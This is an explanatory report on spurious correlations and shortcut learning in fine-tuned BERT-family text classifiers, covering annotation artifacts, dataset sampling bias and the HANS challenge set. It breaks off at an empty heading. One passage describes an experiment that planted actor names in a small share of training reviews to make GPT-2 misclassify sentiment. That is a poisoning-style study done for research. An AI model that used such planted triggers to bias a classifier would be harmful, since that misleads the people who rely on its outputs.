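# Spurious correlations and shortcut learning in text classifiers built on pre-trained encoders such as BERT

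## Text classifiers built on pre-trained encoders, and what a shortcut is

Text classification means giving a text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Since about 2018, developers have commonly built text classifiers by taking a pre-trained encoder, a neural network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers), and training it further on labelled examples. The best-known encoder is BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018. RoBERTa and ModernBERT are later relatives.

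These classifiers can score well by relying on a cue, such as a word or a person's name, that happens to correlate with one label in the training texts. Their accuracy then falls on texts where that correlation doesn't hold. Researchers call the misleading association a spurious correlation, and a decision rule that depends on it a shortcut.

Large language models can also classify text from instructions alone, but they have not replaced encoders. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that fine-tuned models of the BERT family matched and often beat prompted large language models, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and latency. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), which introduced ModernBERT, also says that encoders perform well for their size.

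### From masked words to a classifier

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained their encoder in two stages. The first, pre-training, uses unlabeled text, in this case 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia. A program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and picks 15% of them at random, and the network has to predict each picked token from the words on both sides. The program replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a blank and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. If it picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", the network usually gets "my dog is" and a blank, but occasionally gets "my dog is apple" or the original sentence. Because any token might have been replaced, the network has to keep a vector for every token that reflects its context. As a secondary task, the network also had to predict whether two passages were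 consecutive in the source or paired at random.

The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and gives each token a vector of 768 numbers. Every input begins with an extra token that stands for no word. Classifiers use its final vector, *C*, as the summary vector, which represents the whole input. Devlin and colleagues warn that *C* is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until fine-tuning, because pre-training shapes it only through next-sentence prediction.

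That second stage is fine-tuning. The developer adds one layer, a matrix *W* with a row *w*ₖ for each of the *K* labels. Multiplying each row by *C* gives a score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot C(x))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(w_j \cdot C(x))}$$

Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss over the *N* labelled examples, where *y*ᵢ is the correct label of text *x*ᵢ:

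$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The loss on an example is 0.11 when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 when that probability is 0.1. Gradient descent lowers the total loss by adjusting *W* and every parameter of the encoder. With three labels, *W* has 2,304 parameters and the encoder has 110 million, so almost all the parameters that fine-tuning changes are in the encoder. Devlin and colleagues went through the labelled data three times for each of their sentence-level tasks, and reported that any of their results takes an hour or less on one of Google's cloud processors.

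The formula for *L* contains only texts and labels. Any property of a text that helps raise the probability of the correct label lowers the loss, whether or not a person would accept that property as a reason for the label.

### Natural language inference

Much of the research on shortcuts in text concerns one task, natural language inference (NLI). The classifier takes a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave crowd workers an example of each for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

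| Label | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | "There are animals outdoors." |
| Neutral | "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." |
| Contradiction | "The pets are sitting on a couch." |

Their dataset, SNLI, has 570,152 pairs. The premises are photo captions, and about 2,500 workers wrote the hypotheses, one for each label, without seeing the photos. Captions are short and concrete, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) built a more varied successor, MNLI, described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Its 433,000 pairs take their premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. Only five genres appear in the training data. The "matched" test set covers those five, and the "mismatched" test set covers the rest.

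The larger BERT scored 86.7% on the matched set and 85.9% on the mismatched one, a record in 2018. The drop of less than one point is weaker evidence than it seems that the classifier copes with unfamiliar text. The premises in the two sets come from different genres, but the same group of 387 workers wrote the hypotheses for both, following nearly the same instructions. If those workers had habits that gave the label away (an annotation artifact), the habits are in both test sets.

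### When a correlation is spurious

Take a collection of film reviews, half of them positive. One actor's name appears in 100 of the reviews, and 90 of those are positive. The probability that a review is positive is 0.5 overall and 0.9 given the name. In general a cue correlates with the label when

$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{cue}) \neq P(\text{label})$$

in the training data. That is only half of what makes a correlation spurious. The other half is that the cue does not settle the label in the task itself. A critic can pan a film with this actor in it, and if an editor put another actor's name in the review, the verdict would stay the same. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses this very case: the sentiment of a film review should be invariant to who the actors are, though it is not independent of them. Independence is a matter of counting. Invariance is a judgement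 about the task, and somebody who knows the task has to make it.

A spurious correlation can be real. An actor's name may predict positive reviews because the actor chooses good scripts and the films are better. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, calls such a correlation world-induced, to distinguish it from one created by how the data was sampled, and counts both as spurious if the cue is irrelevant to the task. Whether a cue is relevant depends on the task. For example, the cast list is fair evidence for predicting how critics will receive an unreviewed film.

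Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a language understanding task, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and a positive review. "Amazing" can appear in a negation or a sarcastic remark, so a competent reader does not judge a review by that word alone. In their view, no single word in a dataset that tests understanding should, on its own, provide any information about the label.

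Eisenstein's reply starts with the sentence "the pizza was amazing", in a dataset where reviewers happen to like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Word counts show similar correlations for both words, but only the one with "pizza" is spurious in his causal sense.

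He also shows that a feature can affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose half the positive reviews say that the food "was delicious" and half that it "wasn't disappointing", while the negative reviews are split evenly between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". Neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the label on its own, but changing either one reverses it.

Some of this disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues grant that "amazing" is useful to someone who just wants reviews sorted correctly, but object to it as a test of understanding. For a classifier meant for deployment, Eisenstein's narrower notion seems the better guide, since ignoring "amazing" would make the classifier worse at sorting reviews and ignoring the actor would not. The rest of this report uses "spurious correlation" in that narrower sense.

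### Shortcuts, and why an ordinary test set misses them

The standard account of shortcuts, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions, such as real use. The paper illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. People use shape, but the network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes.

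In text the definition comes to this: a shortcut is a learned decision rule that uses a spurious correlation. The correlation is in the data and the shortcut is in the model. (Usage varies. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, apply "spurious correlation" to the model's dependence itself.)

Developers normally shuffle their labelled examples and set some aside for testing. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, write the resulting assumption as

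$$P_{\text{train}}(X, Y) = P_{\text{test}}(X, Y)$$

where *X* is the text and *Y* the label. Whatever the actor's name predicts in the training reviews, it predicts equally well in the test reviews. Two rules can differ in test accuracy only through texts on which they give different answers, and those may be rare or missing.

Suppose the name appears in 0.3% of reviews, and 90% of those are positive. One classifier ignores the name and is right on 80% of reviews, whether or not they contain it. A second classifier gives the same predictions, except that it labels every review containing the name as positive, so it is right on 90% of those reviews. On a test set from the same source, the classifier with the shortcut scores 0.03 percentage points higher. A larger test set would give a more precise estimate of this difference but would still rank the wrong classifier first.

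Testing on examples where the name and the verdict disagree distinguishes the two. Challenge sets consist of such examples, and worst-group accuracy measures performance on them separately, since a high average can obscure poor results.

### Correlated, readable, used

Writers often confuse three claims about shortcuts that each need separate evidence. In the film example, these are that the actor's name *correlates* with positive reviews, that the name can be *read* from the classifier's vectors, and that the classifier *uses* the name to predict.

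Measuring a correlation only requires counting examples in the dataset. If 90 of the 100 reviews containing the name are positive, the split is eight standard errors from even, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. But this calculation doesn't involve a model, so we can't tell from it how any model behaves. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding and checking shortcuts, lists ten cues that correlate with labels in MNLI and tests whether removing each one changes a model's predictions. Removing six of them changed the predictions of both BERT and RoBERTa. Removing three others changed only BERT's predictions, in every training run, although RoBERTa was trained on data with the same correlations.

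To find out whether the name is readable, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier whose input is the model's internal vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the usual linear form as

$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\text{probe}}\,h + b_{\text{probe}})$$

where *h* is a vector from some layer, *W*_probe and *b*_probe are the probe's own weights, and *g* turns the result into a prediction. Here the researcher would freeze the film classifier, collect the vector *C* for a thousand reviews with the name and a thousand without, and train the probe to tell them apart. If it gets 95% of fresh reviews right, the name is readable from *C*. If it fails, either the information is absent or the probe is too simple to find it.

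Even if a probe finds information in *C*, the classifier may not use it. With two labels, the classification layer's prediction depends on *C* only through the product (*w*_pos − *w*_neg) · *C*. If the name shifts *C* at right angles to *w*_pos − *w*_neg, a probe can detect the shift, but the predicted sentiment does not change.

Probes can detect a property that could not have helped the model in training. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained NLI models on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the label. Probes still told past from present in the models' sentence vectors about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well on models trained on mixed tenses. The models used older kinds of encoder, not BERT.

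*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) deleted information from BERT's vectors and checked whether BERT got worse at predicting words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the most common answer. Deleting that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. A probe could identify broad part of speech (noun, verb and so on) with 92% accuracy, and deleting that information cut word prediction from 94% to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions only cut it to 90%. BERT's final prediction step therefore seems to have needed part of speech but not phrase boundaries, even though probes could read both. Elazar and colleagues suspect that earlier layers had already used the phrase boundaries.

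Such effects may be overstated. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the experiment and found that the original deletion method removes much more than its target. For grammatical relations between words, random deletions on the same scale did more damage than the targeted ones, so the original result cannot show that BERT uses those relations. With a more precise method, word-prediction accuracy fell to 79%, compared with 94% after random deletions. BERT therefore does use grammatical relations, but far less than the original fall from 94% to 7% suggested. Deleting too much makes a property look more important than it is, so this criticism does not undermine the result for phrase beginnings, where deletion did not make predictions worse.

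We can measure how much a classifier relies on the actor's name by changing only the name in a review and seeing how much the prediction changes. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, ran this test on excerpts from IMDB film reviews. They planted one actor's name in positive training reviews and another's in negative ones, and trained GPT-2, a small language model that reads from left to right, to classify the excerpts. The reviews with planted names made up 0.3% of the training set. They then tested the model on the same reviews with different names in them. The figures are percentages of reviews classified correctly.

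| True label | "Positive" actor's name | Original name | "Negative" actor's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

GPT-2 classified 30% of the negative reviews as positive when they contained the original names, and 67% when the "positive" actor's name was substituted. Nothing else in the text changed, so the model was using the name, and the effect was large for a cue that appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews. When the names were in 1% of the training reviews, GPT-2 misclassified every test review whose planted name was associated with the wrong label. Even when the correlation was imperfect, with each name in just 0.1% of the training reviews and a fifth of those reviews carrying the opposite label, a misleading name lowered accuracy by four points.

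## How misleading correlations enter the training data

Most misleading correlations enter training data unintentionally, unlike the actors' names that Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens planted. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, distinguish three ways a cue can become correlated with a label. The label can produce the cue, as when a worker asked to write a contradiction uses the word "nobody". The people who assemble the dataset can select texts in a way that depends on both the cue and the label. Or something in the world can influence both, so that they occur together before anyone collects the data.

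### Crowd workers' writing habits

An NLI label describes how two sentences relate, so it should be hard to guess from the hypothesis alone. Two groups tested this on SNLI and MNLI by training classifiers that received only the hypothesis. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, a simple classifier that takes a text's words and pairs of neighbouring words as input. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network that processes the words in order. The table gives the percentage of hypotheses each classifier labelled correctly, and the score for always choosing the most common label.

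| Dataset | Most common label | fastText | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

Without the premise, both classifiers scored about twice the baseline on SNLI and 17 to 20 points above it on MNLI. Both groups then looked for words that predicted the label, and for annotators' habits that might explain those words.

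| Label | Tell-tale words | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "outdoors", "animal", "instrument", "least" | Replacing a detail with something more general |
| Neutral | "tall", "sad", "favorite", "because" | Adding a detail that the premise doesn't mention |
| Contradiction | "nobody", "no", "sleeping", "cat" | Negating the premise, or describing something incompatible with it |

Some of the workers' writing habits probably came from the instructions. SNLI's workers saw an example about two dogs running through a field, in which the entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors" and the neutral one added a purpose, "to catch a stick". Other habits reflect the premises, which were photo captions. These mostly describe people doing things, so a worker could contradict nearly any of them by writing that the person was asleep. Gururangan and colleagues think "cat" is common in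 contradictions because so many of the photos show dogs.

The length of a hypothesis is also a cue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Some workers seem to have written entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A classifier that never receives the premise can't detect this overlap, so the scores in the first table don't reflect all the cues the workers left.

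No single word accounts for much of the classifiers' accuracy. "Sleeping" is one of the most useful words, but it appears in only about 1% of SNLI's hypotheses. The classifiers reached 67% and 69% accuracy by combining many cues, so it is hard to fix the dataset by removing a few words.

Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and their classifier beat the baseline on six. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets for which workers wrote the hypotheses. On three of the five datasets where people only judged existing pairs, the classifier did no better than the baseline. But a dataset can have artifacts even if nobody wrote its hypotheses. A program made the hypotheses in FN+ by replacing a word in the premise with a supposed paraphrase, and bad replacements often produced ungrammatical sentences labelled "not entailed". In a sample of 50 hypotheses that the classifier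 had correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% in a sample of 50 that it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

Language models can now write the hypotheses instead of crowd workers, but this can make the spurious correlations stronger. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all models from 2023. A fine-tuned BERT that received only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 used "swimming" 16,281 times in 133,629 hypotheses, and 92% of those uses were in contradictions, enough to account for about a third of all the contradictions it wrote. The models also seem to have copied the example in the instructions, as people did. "There", the first word of the example's entailed hypothesis, indicates entailment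 99% of the time in Mistral's data.

Translating a dataset doesn't remove its artifacts. *AmericasNLI* (2021) extends natural language inference (NLI) to languages with very little training data by translating existing examples. The best models that saw only the hypothesis averaged 44% accuracy, against 33% for guessing.

### Individual annotators

Workers also have habits of their own. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied these with BERT on MNLI and two multiple-choice question datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. They first added the writer's ID to each example. An ID has nothing to do with the right answer, but accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI and from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA. (The gain on CommonsenseQA, 1.7 points, could be chance.)

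BERT could often identify who wrote an example from the text alone. Geva and colleagues trained it to recognise the five most prolific writers in each dataset and measured its success by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both false alarms and misses. F1 was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the CommonsenseQA writers, but below 0.5 for the MNLI writers.

They then tested BERT on writers whose work was not in its training data. For five groups of OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. Each group had written only about 45 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are imprecise, but accuracy was lower for all five. On MNLI, accuracy ranged from 4.6 points lower to 2.5 points higher.

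Geva and colleagues tested whether models did worse on unfamiliar writers because those writers had written harder questions. For each of the most prolific writers, they moved between 10% and 30% of the examples into the training data. Accuracy on those writers' remaining examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points in both question datasets, so difficulty can't explain most of the gap there. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed.

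Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for the training and test data. That would expose habits peculiar to one writer, but not those that all the writers picked up from the same instructions, and for MNLI the shared habits look like the larger problem. Gardner and colleagues point out that hiring more writers also tends to cancel out individual habits but not shared ones.

### How people select the texts

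People who build datasets of abusive language usually collect existing texts. A random sample would contain very little abuse, which makes up at most 3% of tweets by one estimate. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined a widely used set of 16,165 tweets that its creators had collected by searching for terms likely to turn up abuse. In this set, 35% of the tweets are abusive. But many of the tweets are about whether women should commentate on football, and the ten words most strongly associated with abuse include "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". In a dataset closer to a random sample of Twitter, the top ten are nearly all obscenities and slurs.

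Collecting texts by search can create a correlation that doesn't exist in the source. Suppose 10,000 tweets mention football and 200 of them are abusive, the same 2% as among all other tweets. Somebody builds a dataset by searching for a phrase that is common in hostile arguments about commentators, and finds 150 of the abusive football tweets and 50 of the harmless ones. In the new dataset, 75% of the football tweets are abusive, so "football" predicts abuse even though every label is correct.

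Wiegand and colleagues tested a classifier trained on the dataset collected by search, using 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, when at most 5% were. They also found that two accounts had written more than 70% of the dataset's sexist tweets and one account had written 99% of its racist tweets, so one person's style and favourite topics can serve as cues for racism.

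The search terms researchers use to find abuse can also affect particular groups of people. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) warns that these terms may be words that members of a protected group use among themselves. Searching for offensive words also turns up plenty of swearing that isn't aimed at anyone. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) found that such searches lower the share of offensive posts that are actually abusive.

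Wiegand and colleagues compared datasets from different websites, so some of the differences they attribute to sampling may come from the sites. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, avoided this by drawing a random sample and a topic-based sample from the same collection. Among Wikipedia comments, 9.5% of the random sample was abusive, compared with 6.2% of the sample chosen by topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism". In a second collection, the figures were 8.1% for the random sample and 9.3% for the topic sample. These differences are far smaller than those between Wiegand's datasets, where abuse ranged from 10% to 58%, and Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling method. However, they measured how much abuse the samples contained and how well a classifier detected it, not which words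 predicted it, so sampling could still explain why a word such as "football" predicts abuse.

### Correlations that exist in the world

For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 short biographies from the web. The task is to predict which of 28 occupations each person has from the biography without its first sentence, which names the job. Gender correlates strongly with the label. In the counts that *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) gives for the same dataset, women make up 93% of the dietitians and men 84% of the composers, after correcting for column headings that appear to be swapped.

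In a set of biographies, the word "she" correlates with being a dietitian because most dietitians are women, not because of instructions given to writers or search terms used to collect the data. A larger random sample of biographies would contain the same correlation. But being a dietitian doesn't depend on gender, and a classifier that uses "she" will tend to miss male dietitians. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", and found that other words still indicated gender.

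Other real-world regularities are closer to legitimate knowledge. One dataset in Poliak and colleagues' survey has hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient", which anyone who knows what experts are can judge correctly without the premise. Their classifier scored 87% on this dataset without seeing the premise, compared with 65% for always guessing the most common label. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias, not strictly wrong for language understanding, though it means those examples don't test whether a model can reason from a premise.

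### Measuring the skew

The pattern of skewed words differs between datasets, so *idSCD* (2026) uses correlations between keywords and labels to infer whether a particular dataset was in a model's training mixture. Measuring the skew of any one word involves estimating both its size and the strength of the evidence that it isn't due to chance.

The odds ratio measures size. It divides the odds of the label among texts with the word by the odds among texts without it:

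$$\text{OR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of texts with the word that do and don't have the label, and *c* and *d* are the same numbers for texts without it. A value of 1 means no association. In one dataset that Wiegand and colleagues examined, 14.3% of the 3,438 posts are abusive, but almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" are in abusive posts. If each mention is in a separate post, the approximate counts are:

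| | Abusive | Not abusive |
|---|---|---|
| With the word | 205 | 51 |
| Without the word | 287 | 2,895 |

The odds are 4 to 1 with the word and 1 to 10 without it, so the odds ratio is about 40.

With rare words the odds ratio is unreliable. A word that appears once, in a contradiction, has an infinite odds ratio for contradiction. Gardner and colleagues therefore test whether a skew is larger than chance would produce. If a word occurs *n* times, *p̂* is the proportion of those occurrences with a given label, and *p*₀ is the proportion expected if the word carried no information, then

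$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. With three equally common labels, *p*₀ is 1/3. Suppose a word occurs 400 times, 180 of them (45%) in contradictions. The standard error is 0.02357, and

$$z = \frac{0.45 - 0.3333}{0.02357} \approx 4.95$$

For one word chosen in advance, this would be overwhelming evidence. But SNLI has 28,000 different words, and some will look skewed by chance. Gardner and colleagues correct for this by dividing their significance level of 1% by 28,000, which puts the threshold at about 4.96. The word in the example falls just short. Its odds ratio is only 1.6, since the odds of contradiction are 180 to 220 with the word and about 1 to 2 without it.

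If the dataset becomes four times as large and the word's proportion stays at 45%, the standard error halves and *z* doubles to 9.9. For a word with 10,000 occurrences, a proportion of 36% is enough to cross the threshold. In both cases, less noise makes the skew easier to detect, although the skew itself has not grown.

Collecting more data in the same way won't remove the skew either. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model of a biased writer in a task with two labels. The writer thinks of examples in which a word is equally common with both labels, but discards those that combine the word with the second label with probability *r*. For every example with the first label that survives, 1 − *r* examples with the second label do. The proportion with the first label is therefore

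$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

With *r* = 0.2 this is 56%, however many examples the writer produces. Gardner and colleagues don't claim that people write this way, only that the outcome is similar. Far fewer words crossed the threshold when they repeated the test on a random 24% of SNLI's training set, as their analysis predicts.

Gardner and colleagues' test finds common words with a modest skew toward one label, which would be missed by ranking words on the proportion of their examples that have that label. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which depends only on this proportion when the labels are balanced, though they adjusted it to play down rare words. In Gardner and colleagues' test, the strongest evidence for the neutral label comes from "for" and "to", which fit the annotators' habit of adding a purpose.

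The formula treats every occurrence as independent, even when one person wrote many of them. If a single worker wrote 300 of the 400 sentences in the example, those 300 are closer to one piece of evidence about that worker's habit than to 300 separate pieces, and *z* overstates how confident we should be that other writers share that habit.

### Which predictive words are a problem

Gardner and colleagues count every word that crosses the threshold as an artifact because they assume that no single word should predict the label in a test of understanding. Eisenstein objects that a cue can be informative without making a model fragile. He uses a toy grammar in which each sentence has a topic (pizza or sushi), a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. Positive pizza sentences and negative sushi sentences each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have probability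 (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.6, 80% of sentences about pizza are positive. Among reviewers who prefer sushi, α might be −0.6, and only 20% of sentences about pizza would be positive. A classifier that relied on "pizza" as a sign of a positive label would then do worse than guessing.

The correlation between "delicious" and positive reviews is more stable because it comes from the word's meaning. Eisenstein argues that word meanings are mostly the same from one source to another, while how often people write about something changes easily. He also shows that Gardner and colleagues' premise would be hard to satisfy. Even in his tiny grammar, α must be zero and exactly half the sentences of each sentiment must contain a negation, or some part of the sentence will predict the sentiment.

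Suppose "terrible" occurs in 1,000 film reviews, 900 of them negative, in a dataset where half of all reviews are negative. Then *z* is 25, and Gardner and colleagues would call the word an artifact. To meet their standard, the dataset would need as many positive as negative reviews containing "terrible", with phrases like "not terrible at all" or "I'd had a terrible day until I saw this" in the positive ones. In Eisenstein's view, the correlation is mostly harmless, because replacing "terrible" with "wonderful" would usually reverse the review's sentiment. Reviewers elsewhere might use more negation, and the share of reviews with "terrible" that are negative might fall from 90% to 80%, but the correlation is unlikely to reverse, whereas one involving "pizza" could. On both views, a classifier that labels "not terrible" as negative is making an error.

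"Nobody" is a harder case because it can affect the correct label, and its effect depends on the premise. If the premise is "A boy is in the pool", changing the hypothesis from "Somebody is in the pool" to "Nobody is in the pool" turns an entailment into a contradiction. If the premise is "The pool is empty", the hypothesis with "nobody" is entailed. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that cues like this are more common in language tasks than irrelevant ones, like an actor's name. A classifier can legitimately use "nobody" together with the premise, but the workers' habits created a spurious correlation that makes the word predictive without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels. Deleting every contradiction that contains a negation would instead make negation a cue for the other two labels.

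## Shortcuts documented in fine-tuned classifiers

A cue in the training data does harm only if the classifier learns to use it. Researchers usually checked for this by collecting examples in which the suspected cue points to the wrong label. Some tested BERT or related models and others tested simpler classifiers, so the evidence about fine-tuned encoders is stronger for some cues than for others.

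### Word overlap in natural language inference

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. They described three versions of this rule, which they called heuristics, each a special case of the one above it in the table.

| Heuristic | The premise entails... | Premise and hypothesis for which this is wrong |
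|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." "The doctor paid the actor." |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." "The actor danced." |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." "The artist slept." |

All three heuristics work well on MNLI. In its training set, 2,158 pairs support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies. These pairs make up less than 1% of the 392,702 training examples. The other two heuristics are right about 95% of the time when they apply. The 261 exceptions are weaker evidence against the lexical overlap heuristic than their number suggests, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care".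 A model could fit those 133 pairs by learning a second shortcut, that a missing negation means contradiction, and still use word overlap everywhere else.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a challenge set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. For each heuristic, five templates produce pairs that it labels correctly and five produce pairs that it labels incorrectly. Every sentence is plausible, so a model can't choose a label by spotting implausible events, such as a book reading a student. When a template depends on how a verb can be used, that verb appears in MNLI at least 50 times in each relevant construction. HANS has two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", and random guessing scores 50%.

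BERT fine-tuned on MNLI scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On HANS, its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the heuristic being tested gave the right answer.

| | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic is right | 95 | 99 | 98 |
| Heuristic is wrong | 16 | 4 | 16 |

The average of the six figures is 55%, which on its own would look like guessing. In fact BERT was answering "entailment" almost every time. (BERT's scores on HANS vary a good deal from one fine-tuning run to another, so the gap between the rows matters more than the exact figures.)

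BERT was right on 39% of pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", and on half of those where the hypothesis was a clause that the premise introduced with a word like "if" or "unless". But it got every pair wrong when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

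McCoy and colleagues think BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, since another researcher had found that the same pre-trained model was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires that distinction. They attribute the model's errors mainly to fine-tuning on MNLI, which did little to train it to use the distinction.

The pairs are also fairly hard for people. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample from HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, and three linguists averaged 97%. However, the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed (75%) and non-entailed (77%) pairs, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why BERT's errors were nearly all in one direction.

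### What HANS-like training examples changed

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to the MNLI training set, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on all six parts of HANS and stayed at 84% on MNLI. BERT could have done this by memorising the templates, so McCoy and colleagues trained it five more times, each time withholding six of the thirty categories of pair from the added data and testing on those six.

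Accuracy on withheld categories averaged 56% across the 15 in which the heuristic is wrong, compared with 12% for BERT trained on MNLI alone. Across the 15 in which the heuristic is right, it averaged 73%, compared with 98%. So some of the gain came from answering "non-entailment" more often, whether or not that was correct. The table shows this more clearly by comparing similar categories with opposite labels. Its figures are percentages correct, and the last column is for models that had no examples of that category in the added data.

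| Premise and hypothesis | Entailed? | MNLI alone | With HANS-like examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably the artists saw the authors." "The artists saw the authors." | No | 8 | 84 |
| "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager." "The lawyers advised the manager." | Yes | 100 | 96 |
| "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor." "The senators ran." | No | 50 | 100 |
| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors." "The banker ran." | Yes | 100 | 3 |
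| "The senators were helped by the managers." "The senators helped the managers." | No | 0 | 0 |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists." "The tourists supported the authors." | Yes | 100 | 0 |

BERT's results on the adverbs are the most encouraging. One training run left out both kinds of adverb, and BERT still treated "probably" and "certainly" differently, so it seems to have used their meanings. Another run left out both the "unless" and the "because" pairs, and BERT rejected nearly all of them, so its 100% score on "unless" doesn't show that it understood the word.

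BERT did worst on passive sentences. When the added data contained only entailed passives, it got all the non-entailed ones wrong, and when the data contained only non-entailed passives, it got all the entailed ones wrong. McCoy and colleagues suggest that in the second case BERT had learned to treat any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment, which would be a new shortcut created by the examples meant to remove the old one.

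McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on other researchers' dataset of comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", with the two animals swapped in the hypothesis. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. They think the gains differed because most HANS sentences are short. The added examples clearly made BERT rely less on word overlap, but the improvement carried over unevenly to sentences unlike those examples.

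### Word overlap in paraphrase detection

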